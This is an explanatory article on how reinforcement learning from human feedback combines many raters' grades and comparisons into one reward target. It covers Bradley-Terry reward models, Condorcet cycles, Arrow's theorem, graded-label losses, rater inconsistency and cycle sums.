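# Combining graded ratings from many raters into one training target when preferences cycle

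## From many raters' grades to one training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, most famously the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of what the systems produce. Raters, also called annotators or labelers, read a model's responses to a prompt and record which one they prefer or how good each one is. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of responses they favored. Because raters disagree, the developer needs a rule for combining their judgments. Choosing that rule is a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn many people's preferences into one decision.

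One of the oldest findings in that field is that a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each member's own preferences are consistent. This is awkward for RLHF because the standard method produces scores, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. But many raters also record how much better one response is than another, and this extra information may help to settle what votes alone leave open.

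### How judgments train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next words in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a model at this stage tends to reproduce whatever its text contained, including harmful passages. When a task has a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass its tests, developers can reward the model for getting it right. When there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better or which explanation is clearer, they use preferences, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. People can usually pick the better of two poems even if they can't yet write one as good or explain the rule they used to choose.

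Raters can judge only a tiny share of the responses a model might give, so developers fit a reward model to stand in for them. This is a function $r$ that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number. Developers often build it from a language model, whose final layer they replace with one that outputs a single score, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. The link between scores and judgments is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

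$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater who sees prompt $x$ prefers response $y$ to response $y'$; $\succ$ means "preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any gap in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of one point gives 73 percent and a gap of three points gives 95 percent. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps.

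Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible. This amounts to minimizing the sum of a penalty, $\log(1+e^{-g})$, over all comparisons, where $g$ is the score of the response the rater preferred minus the score of the other. The penalty is about 0.13 when the preferred response scores two points higher than the other and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

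The last step changes the language model itself. Its policy, $\pi$, is its rule for producing responses: for each prompt, a probability distribution over everything it might write. Training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

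The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The outer average is over prompts $x$ drawn from a collection $D$, and the inner one is over the policy's responses $y$ to a prompt, so the first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures this drift as the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. It is zero when nothing has changed. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts. (Some authors put $\beta$ on the reward instead, so that a large value means a weak penalty.) Without the penalty, the policy would put all its probability on whichever response scores highest, even if the reward model scores that response highly by mistake.

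For a fixed set of scores, the problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often and their scores differ by one point. The new policy gives the higher-scoring response about 2.7 times as often as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$. This is why Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that errors in combining raters' judgments can look minor in the reward model and grow large in the policy.

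Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it starts from the same Bradley-Terry formula. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this formula can express only preferences that fit a single scale of scores, and such preferences never cycle.

### Votes, graded comparisons and absolute grades

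Raters give their judgments in one of three formats. A binary choice records only which of two responses is better. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen raters read pairs of long research reports and had to pick one, with no option for a tie. They also wrote down their main reason, but the researchers used the reasons for quality control and trained only on the choices. Such data don't distinguish a report that won narrowly from one that won because the other report contradicted itself.

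A graded comparison records how strongly a rater prefers one response, as well as which one they prefer. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) chose among "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same" and the two matching answers for B. When they judged 75 of the comparisons again in a later session, they favored the same response in 34 of the 46 cases they had first marked "much" (74%) and 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly" (59%). One would hope for a difference in this direction, but with so few cases it could be due to chance. Some scales don't allow a tie. An early one for Anthropic's Claude models had eight points and no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response.

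An absolute grade goes to a single response, typically on a scale from 1 to 5. Grades could be the most informative format, since a rater who grades three responses also ranks them and states every gap between them, but in practice raters may use the scale coarsely. In the pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), people graded research questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding, and the grades clustered at 1 and 5, so the scale worked almost like a yes or no. Grades can also hide a preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a paper on a public set of such ratings, gives the example of two responses that both earn a 3 for helpfulness, although a rater who saw them side by side would still prefer one. Some developers therefore collect both grades and comparisons. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters first graded each response against fixed requirements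 such as safety and factual grounding, and then compared the responses as wholes.

However raters record their preferences, most of the information about their strength is lost before training. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the data to pairs of a chosen and a rejected response and stores the grades separately.

### Why one model needs one target

The two formulas above have no term for the rater, so all the raters' judgments go into one function $r$ and one policy $\pi$. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each of $n$ raters a personal probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$, and the reward model learns from the plain average of these probabilities. An average of 60 percent could come from a hundred people who all lean slightly toward $y$, or from sixty who are certain of $y$ and forty who are certain of $y'$. Because the reward model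 receives only the average, it fits the same gap in both cases.

The usual reading of Bradley-Terry assumes that each response has a true quality and that raters perceive it with some noise, so disagreement is error and averaging removes it. That suits the hundred raters with mild leanings, but it is wrong for the divided group, where the fit becomes a rule for deciding whose preferences prevail. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likens it to a hidden social welfare function, the economists' term for a rule that turns individual preferences into a collective one. The rule is hidden because it comes with the choice of a loss function.

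How much this matters depends on the raters' role, and Coyne separates three. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case disagreement is mostly noise. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may hold a kind of authority, as a representative sample of the public with standing to decide how the system behaves. In that last role, a disagreement is a dispute to settle, and Coyne suggests majority rule as a natural starting point.

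A developer might avoid the problem by training several models. Halpern and colleagues survey proposals to fit a separate reward model for each group of raters, or to adapt one model to each user. These help when raters disagree about taste. But somebody must still pool the judgments within each group, and a single user seldom supplies enough data to train on. Some preferences also concern what the model does for other people. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the example of not wanting anyone to see instructions for building a bomb. A personal model that refuses to give those instructions doesn't satisfy that preference if everyone else's model provides them.

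Training a model on many raters' judgments requires combining them into a single target. In standard RLHF, this target is a score for each response. It could also be a probability distribution over responses, since a policy is already one.

### Three orderly raters and a majority that cycles

Take three raters who grade three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C | Order, best first |
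|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 | 7 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 | B, C, A |
| Rater 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 | C, A, B |

Each of the three raters has a clear first, second and last choice. Each rater's order comes from numerical grades, so it cannot cycle. If Rater 1 prefers A to B and B to C, then Rater 1 also prefers A to C.

If the raters vote on pairs, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B (10 against 7, and 5 against 0), Raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C (7 against 0, and 10 against 4), and Raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A (4 against 0, and 10 against 5). This is a majority cycle, also called a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

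To match all three majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which would put A above itself. More data cannot help, because the raters have already reported their true preferences for every pair and the contradiction comes from pooling them.

Holding the votes in sequence doesn't resolve the cycle either. If A meets B first and the winner meets C, A wins the first round and C wins the second. If B meets C first, the final winner is A. If C meets A first, it is B. Whichever response sits out the first round wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result. Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose theorem dominates this subject, came to defend the requirement of an orderly group preference on roughly this ground, that the outcome should not depend on the path taken to it.

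Real raters are less neatly opposed than these three, and we would need data to know how often their pooled preferences cycle. The example shows only that pooled preferences can cycle even when each rater is consistent.

### Arrow's theorem and the appeal of grades

One might blame majority voting and look for a better rule. Arrow proved in 1951 that, as long as the raters submit rankings, no rule escapes trouble altogether. Put in terms of raters and responses, and following the statement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), Arrow's conditions are these:

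- The rule must work for every combination of rankings that the raters might submit.
- Its result must always be a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every rater puts one response above another, the result must do so too.
- No rater may be a dictator, someone whose every strict preference becomes the group's no matter what the others think.
- How the result orders two responses may depend only on how the raters order those two, and never on where they place a third.

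With three or more responses, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs meets all but the second, which it fails for the three raters above.

The last condition is the least obvious, and many familiar rules break it. Suppose three voters rank four candidates, and each candidate gets four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a last. One voter submits A, B, C, D, and the other two submit B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter now moves B to the bottom, B falls to 9 and A wins. The group's ranking of A and B has reversed, even though no voter has changed their own ranking of those two. The rule always yields a ranking, but where voters place C and D can affect whether A or B ranks higher.

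Arrow's theorem concerns only rankings. Arrow deliberately left out how strong each preference is, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Grades restore some of that information. Rater 1 prefers A to B by 3 points, while Rater 2 prefers B to A by 10. In a vote these two preferences cancel and Rater 3 decides, but the difference in strength gives some reason to question that result.

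If raters submit grades, and the last condition allows the result for two responses to depend on the grades of those two, then some rules satisfy all five conditions. Ordering responses by their median grade is one such rule when the number of raters is odd. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that grading was a possibility "not included in my theorem".

Combining grades works only if a grade means much the same from one rater to the next. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed the best-known system of voting by grades, require voters to share a common language of grades. If raters may differ widely in what they demand before giving a 7, the grades hold no more information than rankings do, and a close variant of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. Amartya Sen found that numerical utilities, which measure how strongly each person prefers one thing to another, don't remove the impossibility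 either unless those strengths are comparable between people. Anyone who reads across the rows of a table like the one above is assuming that comparability.

Grades also give raters more ways to influence the result, since a rater who can choose any number from 0 to 10 may choose one for its effect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists such incentives among the known weaknesses of ordinary reward learning when raters' preferences differ. Anyone who wants to train a single model on the three raters' grades must therefore ask what target the grades should produce when the majority preferences form a cycle, and whether a rater who knows the rule could shift that target by misreporting.

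## What a grade measures and how it enters a reward model

### What votes leave out

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, by 3 and 5 points, and outvote Rater 2, who prefers B by 10. If the grades measure how much each rater values a response, B is worth more on average, by two thirds of a point. If someone who gives B a 10 and A a 9 replaces Rater 2, A still wins by two votes to one, but is now also worth more on average, by 2.3 points. A developer who sees only the votes on this pair cannot tell the two groups apart.

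The same thing can happen when raters choose with some randomness. Under the Bradley-Terry model, stronger preferences make choices more reliable, so vote shares carry some information about strength. Halpern and colleagues explain why this isn't enough to determine the average difference in utility, even with only two responses. Suppose three raters are indifferent between $y$ and $y'$. Each picks $y$ half the time, and the average difference in utility is zero. In another group, one rater values $y$ more by 4.6 points, and two raters value $y'$ more by 1.07 points each. Under Bradley-Terry, the first rater picks $y$ 99 percent of the time and the other two pick it 25.5 percent of the time. The average is again 50 percent, but $y$ is worth 0.82 points more on average.

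The cause is the shape of the curve that turns utilities into choices. Let $d_i$ be how much more rater $i$ values $y$ than $y'$, and let $F(d_i)$ be the probability that this rater picks $y$. If $F$ were a straight line, $F(d) = \tfrac12 + cd$, then averaging over $n$ raters would give

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i F(d_i) \;=\; \frac12 + c\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i$$

and the vote share would reveal the average difference in utility exactly. But the logistic curve flattens at both ends. If the strong preference doubled from 4.6 to 9.2 points, that rater's probability of picking $y$ would rise by only one percentage point, while the group's average difference would nearly triple. (The same curvature is one way that pooled preferences come to cycle.) Raters who never make mistakes are the extreme case, because their choices depend only on the sign of $d_i$.

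Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show that this missing information matters even when only one person's preferences count. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while a rival improves the wording on two others. The rival wins two comparisons out of three, although the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in wording 0.2. They prove that no training method that learns only which response is better can always find the best model available. Vote shares don't reveal how much better a response is either, because nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice, and nearly everyone also prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one.

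A method that can't always find the best model may still find a good one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF as a "decent utilitarian aligner" in an analysis that clips the rewards. Collecting more information from each rater also helps. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on the structure of preferences, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. Grades measure the strength of preferences more directly, provided that the developer interprets the numbers correctly.

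### What a number has to mean

A developer who averages grades assumes that raters give higher grades to responses they prefer, that every step on the scale is worth the same, and that a 7 means the same thing from every rater.

The assumption about order is the mildest. Rater 1 gave A a 10 and B a 7, so Rater 1 should pick A when the two appear side by side. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1971 finding that people may choose one option directly yet give the other a higher number.

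It is harder to justify treating the steps between grades as equal. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (2018) points out that on a scale running from "very unlikely" to "very likely", nothing guarantees that the labels are the same distance apart. Suppose a fourth response, D, gets a 5 from all three raters. B has a higher average grade than D, 5.67 against 5. But the lowest steps may matter most, because they separate a useless answer from a usable one. If utility is the square root of the grade, D is better, with an average utility of 2.24 against B's 1.94. The ranking of A, B and C doesn't depend on the spacing, because each has one 10, one 0 and a middle grade, which is 5 for A, 7 for B and 4 for C. B has the highest average and C the lowest under any spacing, as long as all three raters share it and higher grades are better.

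If the raters don't share a scale, even this order can change. Suppose a 10-point gap from Rater 2 means the same as a 5-point gap from the others. Halving Rater 2's grades lowers B's total from 17 to 12 and C's from 14 to 12. A's total stays at 15, so A now has the highest average.

Real raters do differ in this way. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) found one of three annotators a little more lenient than the other two. One person's scale can also change over time. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), workers rated how positive or negative 3,207 terms were, from −4 to 4. When a worker rated a term again and gave a different answer, the two ratings were 1.27 points apart on average, and workers were less consistent the more time passed between ratings.

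Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that grades on unknown scales can be worth more than rankings, contrary to what many researchers believe. Suppose two reviewers each score one of two papers, and a coin toss decides who gets which. The lenient reviewer gives a paper of quality $x$ a score of $0.6 + 0.4x$, and the strict one gives it $0.4x$. The papers have qualities 0.5 and 0.25. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.8 and the other scores 0.1, so the higher score is right and the gap is 0.7. If the strict reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.2 and the other scores 0.7, so the higher score is wrong and the gap is 0.5. The size of the gap therefore helps show whether the higher score is right, and a ranking would discard it.

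Wang and Shah show that large gaps favor the better paper in this way whatever the reviewers' scales, as long as each reviewer would give a better paper a higher score. A rule that picks the paper with the higher score more often when the gap is large therefore beats a coin toss. One rule they suggest succeeds 52 percent of the time in this example. So scores on unknown scales contain information that rankings lack, though it helps only a little here.

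Whitfill and Slocum try to avoid the problem by using money as the unit, since five dollars is worth five times as much as one. Five raters gave more than 25,000 judgments of how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, although no money changed hands. This took them roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than simply choosing the better response. The reward model is then trained to make the gap between two responses' scores match the stated amount. On new pairs, its squared error in predicting those amounts was 56 percent smaller than that of a model trained only on choices. This is encouraging, although only the first model was trained on amounts of money. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation to make the raters comparable. This corrects for raters who name large sums out of habit, but it also erases any real difference in how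 much raters care.

### Putting strength into the loss

Some developers use a comparison's grade only to decide whether to keep the comparison. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, treated the top two as the same and dropped comparisons graded at the other two.

Early attempts to use every level adjusted the Bradley-Terry penalty, $\log(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the preferred response's lead in score. Llama 2's developers replaced $g$ with $g - m$, and tried setting $m$ to 3 for "significantly better" and to 2, 1 and 0 for the weaker labels. For a "significantly better" pair, the reward model then has to separate the two responses by three more points to get the same penalty. Developers using the HelpSteer2 data instead multiplied the whole penalty by 3, 2 or 1, so that a strong preference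 counts like several weak ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects that people choose these numbers by hand, without any account of how raters decide which label to use.

Liu and colleagues gave one such account. They turn each label into a number $z$ between 0 and 1 and minimize

$$-z\,\log\sigma(g) \;-\; (1-z)\,\log\sigma(-g)$$

where $g$ is now the score of the first response minus the score of the second. For a single pair, this penalty is smallest when $\sigma(g) = z$. A label worth 0.75 therefore asks for a gap of 1.1 points, while a label worth 1 asks for a gap as large as possible, just as an ordinary vote does. The method assumes that the average label across raters equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Liu and colleagues call this the "wisdom of the crowd", after a 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight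 of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

To make the assumption more likely to hold, Liu and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means 75 percent of people would prefer that response. But raters would then be forecasting a vote instead of reporting their own preferences. A rater who barely cares about a spelling mistake, but knows that everyone would prefer the corrected version, should choose the strongest label. Liu and colleagues also prove that, if their assumption holds, graded labels and plain votes give every reward model the same expected loss, so with unlimited data both would lead to the same scores. These graded labels reduce noise, but they can't distinguish the group in which Rater 2 prefers B by 10 points from the one in which Rater 2 prefers it by 1 point.

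The reduction in noise can still be useful. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models as reward models, using labels simulated with a much larger reward model. On RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the smaller model's accuracy was 76.7 percent with yes-or-no labels, 80.2 percent with three levels and 81.0 percent with five. The other model improved from 82.4 percent with yes-or-no labels to 85.8 percent with five levels. The researchers generated the labels to satisfy their assumption, so these results show what grades could add if it held. The experiment did not test whether human raters satisfy it.

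Afsharrad and colleagues do not fix in advance what each label is worth. They use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Picture the possible score gaps $s = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$ as a line, with thresholds $\zeta_k$ dividing it into one stretch for each label. The probability that a rater chooses label $k$ or a lower one is

$$P(\text{label} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s)$$

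Suppose there are five labels, from "much worse" to "much better", with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. If $y$ scores one point higher than $y'$, the model predicts "much better" with probability 27 percent, "slightly better" with 35 percent and "about the same" with 20 percent, leaving 18 percent for the two labels that favor $y'$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the label the rater chose. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the scores, so the steps between labels no longer have to be equal. But all raters share one set of thresholds, so the method still assumes everyone means the same thing by "slightly better".

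To test the method, Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of seven to eight billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose human raters used a seven-level scale. The table compares their best-performing version, which places the thresholds symmetrically around zero, with the best of three older losses. It reports average accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

| Training data | Language model | Learned thresholds | Best older loss |
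|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 84.3 | 80.2 (added margin) |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 77.9 | 80.0 (multiplied penalty) |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 76.8 | 80.7 (soft labels) |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 80.7 | 80.5 (soft labels) |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 74.9 | 75.6 (multiplied penalty) |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 76.4 | 73.0 (multiplied penalty) |

Learned thresholds do better in three of the six comparisons here and four of six on another benchmark, RM-Bench, so they aren't clearly more accurate. They are still a reasonable default because the developer doesn't have to choose numbers by hand.

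The new model predicted the strength of preferences better than models trained with the older losses. On 448 new comparisons, it predicted the rater's exact label 30 percent of the time and came within one level 73 percent of the time. The best of the older models, with thresholds fitted after training, managed 16 and 49 percent. The paper also reports that when the new model ranked a pair wrongly, it did so by 0.5 points on average, compared with 3.8 for plain Bradley-Terry. Some of this difference may come from the scale of the scores, because the new method penalizes large thresholds, which also keeps the scores from growing large.

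Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, assume still less. Their method uses only the order of strengths, and it can restrict this to comparisons by the same rater. If a rater calls one preference "clear" and another "slight", the reward model should give the clear one a larger gap, but how much larger is left open. For two comparisons with score gaps $s_1$ and $s_2$, where the first preference is the stronger, training maximizes

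$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

This is the probability of drawing the stronger comparison first, then the weaker, and last a dummy entry with a gap of zero. The dummy entry pushes both gaps above zero, so that the preferred response scores higher in each pair. A gap of 2 for the stronger comparison and 1 for the weaker gives a probability of 0.49, and swapping the gaps gives 0.22. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

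Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses to 5,323 prompts, with four judgments for each pair. They tried three measures of strength and averaged the results over 30 training runs. Ranking comparisons by how far the four raters agreed improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Ranking them by stated strength improved it by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response time did not help, although psychologists associate faster decisions with stronger preferences. The researchers suggest that stated strengths are noisy, and that there was little to rank because raters had only two levels to choose from and used one more often than the other.

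Agreement, the measure that worked, is again a share of votes. Four raters can agree on a preference that none of them feels strongly, as they would about the spelling mistake. Benchmarks such as RewardBench check only whether a reward model puts two responses in the right order, so a loss can produce high scores on them even if the model doesn't learn how strong the raters' preferences are.

### Learning how each rater uses the scale

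A developer can also learn from data how to predict other people's grades from a particular rater's. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they feel discussing politics at family gatherings. The workers answered on an 11-point scale from −5 to 5. The researchers then used answers from some of a group of 20 workers to predict the other 19 workers' answers.

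The researchers compared two methods. Regularized averaging pulls the observed distribution of answers toward the typical distribution across all questions. The other method used a small neural network that learned from other questions how particular workers' answers related to those of the rest. On the 11-point scale, the network needed 54 percent fewer raters to predict as well as averaging did. On a 5-point scale it needed 44 percent fewer, so it predicted as well with about ten raters as averaging did with eighteen. When the researchers reduced the answers to two options, the network still needed about seventeen.

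Averaging does so much worse on the finer scales because it discards most of the detail in the ratings. Its estimate of how many people would answer 2 or lower uses only whether each rater did so. A network can learn that one rater is harsh, and that a −1 from this rater suggests milder answers from everyone else. A two-option scale provides little such detail.

The savings fell to 36 percent on the 11-point scale and 29 percent on the 5-point scale when the researchers used losses like those that train reward models. Training the network also requires extra answers. Counting these, the saving is about 20 percent in their worked example with 10,000 questions and a 5-point scale. The method depends on the same people answering many questions, and the questions here were about the workers themselves rather than a model's responses. It predicts the spread of a population's grades, so the developer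 must still decide what a model should do when those grades conflict.

### Do raters mean what they report?

All these methods assume that a grade reflects a preference. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether grades and direct comparisons imply the same preferences. Thirteen crowdworkers graded responses from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with four judgments for each item. The grades and the comparisons implied different preferences about 60 percent of the time. A similar test with GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same figure.

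This figure overstates the conflict between the two formats. In 45 percent of cases, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, which is unsurprising on a 7-point scale where many responses get the same grade. The two formats gave opposite winners in 14 percent. Different people also supplied the grades and the comparisons, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between raters. Bansal and colleagues found 63 percent agreement between one rater's comparisons and the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Scoring their table of grades against comparisons the same way also gives about 63 percent, so the change of format may have added little to the existing disagreement between raters.

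The format people used to judge responses affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one model on grades from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, used each to pick the best of 64 responses, and measured how often people preferred the pick to a response from a stronger model. When people judged by comparing, the comparison-trained model raised this share by 11.2 percentage points and the grade-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by grading, the comparison-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the grade-trained model by 5. This suggests that people attend to somewhat different qualities when they grade and when they compare, though the gap under grading is small.

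Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that developers should ask whether raters' judgments are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Raters may also read the same question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean supportive. Each may apply that reading consistently, so repeating the question wouldn't expose the difference.

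To see how common such problems are, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one rater had scored nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 cases, or 20 percent. One rater gave the same short greeting a 10, a 50 and a 100. In PluriHarms, whose raters judge how harmful prompts are, the share was 36 percent, but this is hard to interpret because four of the seven pairs of prompts differed enough in meaning that one deserved a higher rating. On the three pairs that did mean the same thing, ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases. One rater gave a 100 and a 0 to two wordings of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

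Such errors did not cancel out in PluriHarms, where the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The choice of raters therefore affects the outcome, but this doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, since someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters by consistency would produce better reward models.

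*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment that secretly swapped people's recorded choices. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. This suggests that people barely remember many of their choices between unfamiliar texts, though they can forget a choice that was sincere when they made it.

Defenders of current practice can reply that a rater who picks A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, and that a statistical model can learn it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that people construct from real considerations. They also agree that many judgments are probably stable, especially those between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one. They worry about value-laden questions, where a model of random error can't distinguish a weak preference from a reaction to the wording or an answer with no preference behind it.

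Developers can also change how they ask raters for their preferences, as with Liu and colleagues' 75 percent guideline. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested with human studies whether researchers can lead people to express preferences in a form closer to what a training method assumes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving raters a small share of the items twice, which lets developers measure the problem in their own data at modest cost.

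## Why pooled preferences cycle, and how often

### Three sources of cycles

The cycle among the three raters comes from disagreement alone, because each of them ranks the responses consistently. In real data, a cycle can also come from a single rater whose preferences cycle, or from random mistakes. The source matters because a developer has good reason to correct mistakes, but not to discard real disagreement.

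In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that some people's choices cycle in a predictable way. He used a series of gambles in which the prize got slightly smaller as the chance of winning got slightly larger. Between neighboring gambles, some participants chose the larger prize, but between the two ends of the series they chose the better odds. A rater could cycle in the same way by choosing the friendlier of two answers when they are about equally accurate and the more accurate one when the difference in accuracy is large. Jiang, Lim and colleagues point out in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2008) that anyone who judges by several criteria can end up in such a cycle.

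Random mistakes produce cycles at a rate that is easy to work out. Suppose a rater truly prefers A to B to C, but gives the wrong answer on each pair with probability $e$, independently of the other pairs. The answers cycle if the rater gets only A against C wrong, or gets the other two pairs wrong and that one right. The total probability is

$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

A rater who is wrong 10 percent of the time cycles on 9 percent of trios, and one who flips a coin cycles on 25 percent.

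Asking the same raters again helps identify the source of a cycle. If the rater with the 10 percent error rate judges each pair three times and we take the majority answer, the cycle rate falls from 9 to 2.7 percent. A cycle like Tversky's recurs in the same direction even with repeated questions. If each rater's answers are consistent but the pooled answers still cycle, the source is disagreement between raters, which repetition doesn't remove.

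### The cycle sum

A majority cycle is easy to spot with three responses, but a developer also needs to know whether scores can reproduce the sizes of the margins. Let $m(y,y')$ be the margin of $y$ over $y'$, so that $m(y',y) = -m(y,y')$. The cycle sum of three responses is the total of the margins around the loop:

$$C(a,b,c) = m(a,b) + m(b,c) + m(c,a)$$

When the data give a margin for every pair of responses, those margins can be written as differences between scores, with one score per response, if and only if every cycle sum is zero. If $m(y,y') = s(y) - s(y')$ for some scores $s$, then each score in a cycle sum appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero.

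For the other direction, suppose every cycle sum is zero. Pick any response $z$ and give each response $y$ the score $s(y) = m(y,z)$, its margin over $z$. For any two responses $y$ and $y'$, the loop through $z$ gives

$$m(y,y') + m(y',z) + m(z,y) = 0$$

Since $m(z,y) = -m(y,z)$, this rearranges to $m(y,y') = s(y) - s(y')$, as required.

Jiang and colleagues call this quantity the curl. They warn that checking loops of three isn't enough when some pairs have no data, and give an example in which every available loop of three sums to zero but a loop of six does not.

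A developer might ask only that the preferred response in each pair get the higher score, whatever the size of the gap. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, such scores exist exactly when there is no majority cycle, and that any majority cycle of more than three responses contains a cycle of three. Having no majority cycle is a weaker condition than having a zero cycle sum. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by 0.2, scores can match every majority, but no scores can reproduce the margins because the cycle sum is 0.2.

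The margins must also be on the same scale as the scores. Suppose A, B and C have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0. The vote margins around the loop are then 0.46, 0.46 and −0.76, which add up to 0.16 even though the votes fit the model perfectly. The right margin for this model is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of votes for the first option in each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* defines its cycle sum this way, and here it gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The three raters' votes still don't fit the model on this scale, because each two-thirds majority has log-odds of 0.69, which makes the cycle sum 2.08.

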